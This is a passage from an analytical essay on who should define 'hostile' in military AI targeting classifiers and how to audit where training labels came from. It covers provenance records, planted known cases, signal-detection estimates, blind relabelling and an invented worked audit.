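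Secrecy limits what such experts can do. The directive's second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, is not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page on a British military ethics website. An army can give a few experts security clearances, but it chooses who they are and what they see, and they can't tell the public much about what they find. Even with full access, expertise wouldn't settle how to weigh a soldier's life against a villager's. Although SIPRI's experts largely agreed about surrender, specialists remain divided over how specific a target profile must be.

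Panels could also include people from the population the program will watch. They suffer the false positives, and they have local knowledge needed to judge whether a label is right, such as who carries a gun to a festival. SIPRI's workshop discussed an armed drone trained to hold fire when someone raised both arms. Several participants warned that people in other cultures may surrender with different gestures, which a local panel could identify.

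JSP 936 comes close to requiring such panels. Staff must involve "users" in developing and testing a system, and a footnote counts people "affected by the system" as users. Read literally, this includes the villagers under the drone. The ministry probably meant soldiers and maintenance staff, but the directive separately requires staff to assess the effects on the targets of military action. It also recommends that AI used abroad be compatible, where practicable, with the host nation's legal and ethical considerations.

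The danger to panel members is the most serious objection. An armed group could kill them as collaborators, and their families might suffer too. Members who learned which behaviour the program treats as suspicious could also reveal it, willingly or under threat, and fighters would then avoid that behaviour. Keeping the members anonymous would help protect them, but outsiders couldn't check whether the army had just picked its supporters. Refugees abroad would be safer, though their knowledge might be out of date and some may have fled from the group they would be judging. Predicting villagers' votes through jury learning wouldn't remove the danger, because some villagers would still have to label footage.

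A more limited role would reduce these risks. The army could ask panel members about daily life, using old footage from another district, and allow them to challenge a "hostile" label but never to propose one. Nobody could then accuse them of putting a neighbour on a target list, although an armed group might still press them to clear its own men. If soldiers and villagers had equal say over the criterion itself and split the difference, they would get 2.47, the same figure that someone who considers both errors equally bad would choose. That result depends on the invented numbers and on equal representation, which an army at war is unlikely to grant.

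The remaining answer is that nobody should set a criterion, because no classifier should assign a person's status. That status can depend on things outside the picture and can change within seconds. Face recognition can establish who a man is but not whether he has surrendered, as Articles of War points out. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, adds that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it, and that small groups write the algorithms. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as a weapons depot, which rules out attacks on people. The Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

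This is the most convincing answer for weapons that attack without a person's approval, since nobody would be there to notice that the man has dropped his rifle. It is less convincing for programs that advise people. If an army switched them off, soldiers would still judge who is a fighter, each using their own unrecorded and untested criterion. A ban on status labels would also be easy to evade. A program could output only "adult male" and "long object", and a standing order could require operators to treat that combination as a fighter.

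A complete ban would remove protective uses as well. SIPRI is as concerned about programs that overlook civilians as about those that mistake them for fighters. Its example is a system that was never trained on images of people in wheelchairs and so fails to detect them near a target. A program barred from classifying people can't warn an operator that someone in the frame is a child or is surrendering. An army could allow only labels that count against an attack and leave every decision in favour of one to a person. Operators would then need to understand that the warnings are incomplete. If the program doesn't recognise a local gesture of surrender, it gives no warning, and a hurried operator may take that as permission to fire.

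## How to audit where targeting labels came from

No matter who defines a target, an army will usually already have many labels made under an older definition, or under none. An audit has to establish who made those labels, how much evidence the annotators required before answering "hostile", and how often they were wrong. Civilian developers already use many of the necessary steps, though rarely all in one project. Other steps have only been proposed, especially those that deal with what an annotator stood to gain or lose. The audit starts with records of which unit wrote each label, because units can't be compared without them.

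### What existing standards record

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes that training data come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. Its questions cover who paid for the dataset, who collected it, how much the collectors earned and whether the creators kept the raw data. A datasheet isn't meant to track provenance or prove what a dataset contains. It also describes the dataset as a whole, so the entry "soldiers and contractors labelled the footage" could be true without showing which of them labelled a man beside a motorcycle as hostile.

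Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. In *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, Jain, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) point out that both data statements and datasheets are hard for software to read because people write them in ordinary prose without a standard structure. Their format, Croissant-RAI, has separate fields for the labelling platform, the annotators' demographics, the guidelines and any automatic tools. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) adds a fixed choice between experts, non-experts and an AI model as the annotator.

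*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on labelling itself. Developers use its form to record the exact instructions, the pay, any perspectives they sought or screened out, and whether the annotators included members of the communities a program will affect. They also have to consider whether a change of definition would make the data less useful, as it would if an army had widened "operative" to include police officers. An earlier version of this work, *Whose Ground Truth?* (Denton, Díaz and colleagues, 2021), advises developers to release each annotator's answer beside the merged label. For the frame that three of five annotators labelled "rifle", this would preserve the two answers of "shovel".

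Some newer formats attach information to individual labels. MLCommons (2026) announced that version 1.1 of Croissant, its format for describing datasets, includes machine-readable provenance. The *Croissant Format Specification* has one example in which each label carries its annotator's code, age and gender, and another in which software produced the labels. Neither example has a field for the annotator's unit, rewards or recent losses. A defence ministry could add these fields because the format accepts terms from outside vocabularies.

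The closest match to what a targeting audit needs comes from medical imaging. Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, describe a record for each annotation that can include the annotator's identity, credentials and institution, the date, the tool, the minutes spent, whether a person or a program did the work, and who reviewed it. Their automatic check requires only an identity and either a date or a tool. They work for Princeton Medical Systems and are promoting their own standard, but they acknowledge that a bad dataset in their format is still bad, only "*visibly* bad".

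Muthu and Shalen also scored four well-known medical datasets on provenance, and the average was 0.4 out of 5. The makers of one dataset had removed the identities of their radiologists, so when Muthu and Shalen converted part of it to the new format, they could only enter "Radiologist Panel" as the annotator throughout. An army that strips names from its labels without replacing them with codes would also permanently lose the record of which annotator made each label.

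Research papers often omit the details that matter most when combatants do the labeling. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study of papers that trained classifiers on Twitter posts. About 75% of the papers with new human labels gave some information about the annotators, but none reported what crowd workers were paid. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than a quarter of 602 dataset papers reported when the data were collected. Without knowing the pay and the dates, an auditor can't tell whether labels changed when the rewards did.

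### A record for each label

A targeting project could combine these standards and add what they lack. The entries in the middle column are invented.

| What to record | Example | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator code | K-17 | Muthu and Shalen; MLCommons |
| Role and unit | Drone operator, 2nd Battalion | Muthu and Shalen have specialty and institution; the unit is a proposal |
| Date and time | 14 March, 02:40 | Muthu and Shalen have the date |
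| Evidence seen | Nine seconds of infrared video; a briefing on motorcycle attacks | Muthu and Shalen name the source image; the rest is a proposal |
| Instructions | Version 3, in translation | Díaz and colleagues, once per dataset |
| Rewards in force | Two days' leave per confirmed strike | Díaz and colleagues cover pay, once per dataset; the rest is a proposal |
| Changes | A captain changed "can't tell" to "hostile" at 03:10 | Muthu and Shalen have the reviewer's decision; keeping the first answer is a proposal |
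| Person or model | A program suggested "hostile" and a person accepted | Muthu and Shalen; *Datasheets Aren't Enough* |

The evidence field should include briefings and files as well as video. Díaz and colleagues cite a study in which medical experts were more likely than non-experts to wrongly report that a text stated a medical fact, because they already knew it was true. An intelligence officer who has read a man's file could similarly report seeing a rifle that isn't visible in the video. The language of the instructions also matters. Fleisig and colleagues describe Venezuelan image annotators whose apparent errors came from translation, because some Spanish words covered a slightly different set of objects from the English ones.

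Keeping the first answer would have preserved the word "children" in Uruzgan. *The Consensus Trap* reports that projects rarely document even small discretionary choices, such as how an annotator crops an image or handles a near miss. Soldiers won't type long explanations for every frame, so the form needs to be short. It needn't include rewards and losses, because the project could keep a calendar of orders, bonuses, casualties and workload for each unit, and software could match it to the labels by date.

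Arda and colleagues found a good reason to record who drafted each label. For 102 of the papers in their benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted a description of the dataset, and at least three people then checked every entry. The researchers later repeated the process for ten of these papers, starting from a draft by GPT-5.4 instead. On those ten, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.673 to 0.930, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.824 to 0.634. Most other models' scores barely changed. Human checking had not removed the advantage of the model that wrote the draft. If an army's classifier proposes labels and analysts confirm them, the army shouldn't use those labels to test the same classifier.

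Auditors of an old archive have to reconstruct what they can and record the rest as "unknown". As a simple check, they can then count how many labels of each kind came from each source. Geiger and colleagues recount the case of a program that supposedly recognised criminals from their faces. The photos of criminals came from police and the other photos from professional profiles, so critics argued that the program had mostly learned to recognise smiles. If an army's "hostile" frames came from attack drones and its "not hostile" frames from surveillance aircraft, a program trained on them could learn to recognise the camera.

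### Testing the labels

Labelling projects already plant items with clear answers to catch careless annotators, and Fleisig and colleagues consider this a promising way to check quality without punishing honest disagreement. For targeting, auditors would add footage of people whose status is already known to the ordinary queue, then count how many known civilians each group of annotators marks as hostile.

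To compare two groups, auditors need enough cases. If the groups' true false-positive rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of known civilians per group is about

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of audits in which the groups don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Telling a rate of 5% from one of 10% takes about 435 known civilians per group, and telling 5% from 7% takes about 2,200. If a group makes no errors in 300 cases, auditors can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. Even a 1% rate could mean 9,500 wrongly marked civilians in a population of a million that includes 50,000 fighters.

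These have to be separate people. If auditors use ten frames of each man, and an annotator's errors on frames of the same man correlate at 0.5, then 435 frames contain only about as much information as one frame each of 79 different men.

With known fighters as well, auditors can estimate each group's criterion by the methods of signal detection theory. Let F be the share of known civilians marked hostile, H the share of known fighters marked hostile, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

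d′ = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −z(F)

Testing labelers with planted cases separates poor sensitivity from a low criterion, but it doesn't show why the criterion is low. It also misses errors on kinds of people the planted cases don't include. The bias probably affects mostly ambiguous frames, so clear pictures will miss most of it, and auditors need some blurred footage of people they have identified by other means. The test can't catch soldiers who knowingly write false reports, as some did in Colombia, because they could label every planted case correctly.

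In **blind relabelling**, an independent panel relabels a random sample of old frames without knowing the first label, which unit wrote it or whether a strike followed. Researchers have used blind repetition with fingerprint examiners. The method works even when nobody knows the right answers, but it shows only where the panel and the unit differ, not which is right. If some of the original annotators also relabel their own frames, auditors can estimate ordinary inconsistency and subtract it from the difference between the panel and the unit.

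The main danger is that the panel shares the annotators' bias. If retired officers from the same army repeat 80 of a unit's 100 mistakes, the audit will find only the other 20, and the unit's error rate will appear to be a fifth of what it is. The choice of panel can matter even for ordinary text. *The Consensus Trap* cites a study in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments. It would be safer to use two panels with different loyalties, such as military analysts from another country and people who have lived in the district, and to examine the frames on which they disagree.

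Without planted cases, auditors could estimate each group's answers with NUTMEG. In simulations by Ivey and colleagues, the method overestimated disagreement between groups when real disagreement was rare, so a small gap between two units might not be real. It was also less accurate for the smaller group.

Auditors could compare labels from before and after a new reward, a faster workload or a deadly attack. This use is only proposed, but historians and economists have made similar comparisons with wartime killings, and *The Consensus Trap* reports that image tags about race and weight became more common during social unrest. The comparison can reveal a shift in labelling, but not a bias that was there all along. Auditors could also mistake a real change in the filmed area for a change in the annotators, so they need a comparison group that labelled similar footage without experiencing the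 same reward, workload or attack.

**Retraining without one group.** Sylolypavan and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each doctor's labels. Auditors could instead remove one unit's labels, retrain the program and compare the two versions on known cases. This would show them how much that unit affects the finished program, which they can't tell from the labels alone. They should also retrain after removing the same number of labels at random, because shrinking the dataset can itself change the program. If every unit makes the same mistake, removing one unit's labels will change little.

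**Later-verified identities.** In medicine, developers can sometimes check a label against a biopsy, and *Healthsheet* (2022), a documentation form for health data, includes a question about the share of labels confirmed this way. The military equivalent would be to pick labels at random and look for prisoner records, death certificates, relatives or neighbours that could confirm who each person was. This can reveal errors that all annotators and panels share, but it misses people nobody can identify, who may differ from the rest. Auditors also have to write down each label's definition before they begin, so that all investigators classify an armed group's fundraisers, for example, the same way.

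### Expert review of selected labels

No army will relabel everything, and *The Achilles' Heel of AI* (Cook and Klawa, 2025) makes a defence-industry case for reviewing only the labels that matter most. Dave Cook works for The Training Data Project and Tim Klawa for Figure Eight Federal. They draw on their experience supporting large labelling projects for the US Defense Department and intelligence agencies, but they also have a professional interest in how the government runs such projects.

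Their rule is to label an example x if

expected improvement in the program from x / cost of labelling x > τ

where τ is a threshold that the project sets. The program first suggests labels, and experts then review examples that are ambiguous, new or risky. In Cook and Klawa's example, a rare surveillance aircraft that is partly hidden and that the program has mistaken for a cargo plane deserves an expert's time. A clear picture of an ordinary airliner doesn't. They report that models trained on a varied 20% of a dataset came within 5% of the performance of models trained on all of it.

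Sending experts the frames on which the program has low confidence or people disagree makes sense for aircraft when time is scarce, but it is likely to miss a prejudice that the labelers share. The platoon that called every motorcyclist hostile agreed on every frame, and a program trained on its labels would label motorcyclists hostile with high confidence, so the rule would not send those frames to experts.

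Measured improvement can also be misleading. Cook and Klawa themselves showed that a model can look accurate with 25% of its labels wrong if the validation data, the examples used to check it, contain the same errors. Correcting the riders' labels would then lower the program's measured performance, and under the rule the correction would count as a waste of money.

A small random sample would largely solve the selection problem. Fifteen of the platoon's 100 frames were wrong, so 20 frames drawn at random from a large archive with that error rate would include at least one mistake 96% of the time. The expert would still have to know about market day to notice the mistake.

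### An invented audit from start to finish

The figures in this example are all invented. An army has 27,000 labels, each for one person in a drone frame. A drone battalion and an analysis office in the capital each wrote 12,000 of them, and a developer copied the other 3,000 from strike reports. Halfway through the battalion's labeling, an ambush killed six of its soldiers.

The auditors start with the records. All 3,000 labels from strike reports are "hostile", and no report explains how anyone identified the dead, so the auditors set these labels aside. The other 24,000 labels have annotator codes and dates.

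The project had planted 435 known civilians and 200 known fighters in each group's queue. The battalion marked 44 of the civilians as hostile, and the office marked 22. If both groups mislabeled civilians at the same rate, a gap at least that large would appear by chance in about one audit in 200. The battalion's results are much more informative when split by date.

| Group | Known civilians marked hostile | Known fighters marked hostile | d′ | Criterion |
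|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 22 of 435 (5%) | 128 of 200 (64%) | 2.0 | 1.64 |
| Battalion before the ambush | 11 of 217 (5%) | 64 of 100 (64%) | 2.0 | 1.64 |
| Battalion after the ambush | 33 of 218 (15%) | 83 of 100 (83%) | 2.0 | 1.03 |

Before the ambush, the battalion labelled just like the office. Afterwards it required less evidence to label someone a fighter, while its ability to tell fighters from civilians seems not to have changed. Each of the battalion's d′ figures has a margin of error of about 0.4, though, so a modest change is possible. If 5% of the people in the footage are fighters, the soldiers labelled as though a miss were about five times as bad as a false positive before the ambush and 18 times as bad afterwards.

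The soldiers might reply that there were more fighters in the valley after the ambush, which would justify a lower criterion. To check, three analysts from an allied country relabel 2,000 of the battalion's frames from each period without seeing the dates. By majority vote, they mark 87 people as hostile in the earlier frames and 90 in the later ones. In the same frames, the battalion had marked 160 and 371. The panel had marked 48% of the fighters and 2% of the civilians in the planted cases, so if the share of fighters had doubled to 10%, it should have marked about 133 people in the later frames. The battalion's labeling therefore changed much more than the footage did.

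Next, the auditors retrain the program, which flags anyone who scores at least 0.2. They test each version on all the planted cases, which they kept out of the training data.

| Training labels | Known civilians flagged (of 870) | Known fighters flagged (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| All 24,000 | 132 | 332 |
| Without the battalion's 6,000 later labels | 44 | 256 |
| Without 6,000 labels chosen at random | 130 | 330 |

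Without the later labels, the program would flag about 96 fewer civilians in a crowd of 1,000 people with 50 fighters, but it would also miss nine or ten more fighters. The auditors can report that trade-off, but somebody with the authority to set the criterion has to decide whether to accept it. The result also depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, removing these labels would make little difference, because they are only a quarter of the total and the other annotators outvote them.

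So far, the office's labels look like the better ones. After a ceasefire, investigators try to trace 300 randomly chosen people whom the office, or the battalion before the ambush, had labelled hostile. They identify 120, of whom 72 were civilians. Any number of the other 180 could also have been civilians, so the true share among the 300 is between 24% and 84%.

The pattern among the identified people is more useful than the total. Civilians made up 36 of the 80 people on foot but 36 of the 40 motorcyclists, who were mostly traders on their way to market. When the auditors show the allied panel the frames of those 36 civilian riders, it marks 31 of them as hostile. The earlier checks missed this mistake because the planted cases included almost no motorcyclists, and because the office had made the same mistake as the battalion, so removing the battalion's labels couldn't expose it. The auditors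 now need someone from the district to help relabel the riders, and a new set of planted cases that includes motorcyclists.

### Secrecy, anonymity and cost

An army can reasonably refuse to publish its footage, which may reveal what its drones can see and where they fly. It could instead let auditors with security clearances work in its offices and take out only counts, such as "22 of 435". Even a count can help an enemy, because fighters would start to walk if the army announced that its program flags most motorcyclists. The auditors could publish the overall error rates and sample sizes immediately, but share the details only with a parliamentary committee or a court until the army has corrected any faults they found.

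A security clearance doesn't make an auditor independent, so the command that produced the labels shouldn't choose its own auditors or wait to see the results before deciding which to release. A parliament or an ombudsman could appoint the auditors and agree in advance which figures will be published.

The army might also show auditors a cleaner file than the one it uses. Muthu and Shalen provide their dataset with a checksum, a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. An army could publish the checksum of a secret dataset without revealing its contents. Auditors could then confirm that they had received that version, though they'd still have to check that the deployed program had been trained on it. This use of checksums is a proposal, and the check could form part of a weapons review.

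Annotators need protection from the enemy and from their own superiors. Díaz and colleagues warn that publishing demographic details with a dataset can make annotators identifiable. The details in a military record would do so quickly, since a battalion may have only one female captain. Arda and colleagues released every rating under a pseudonym, with a separate table of each person's role, experience and workload. A military project could use stable codes in the same way, store the names separately, and report results only for groups of, say, ten or more. Auditors could then still find an unusually lenient annotator without exposing that person to the public.

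The army should also promise not to punish annotators for honest errors on planted cases. Otherwise, they have a reason to guess which frames are tests or to copy their colleagues' answers. The promise shouldn't cover deliberately false reports, which are a matter for prosecutors.

Relabelling costs far less than establishing known cases. If each frame takes a minute, the three panel members in the invented audit need 200 hours in total to relabel their 4,000 frames. At $24 an hour, the top rate that Enabled Intelligence advertised for an annotator, this costs $4,800. If an investigator needs four hours to establish who each of the 870 civilians and 400 fighters is, the known cases take 5,080 hours, or about $122,000 at the same rate. Investigators would charge more than annotators, and some would need guards and interpreters.

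The total would still be tiny compared with the budget for the Sequoia labelling contract. Access to places and people is the harder problem, because it is difficult to build a file of known civilians in a district that the army can see only from the air. The file also becomes less useful over time, because annotators begin to recognise a planted case after seeing it a few times.
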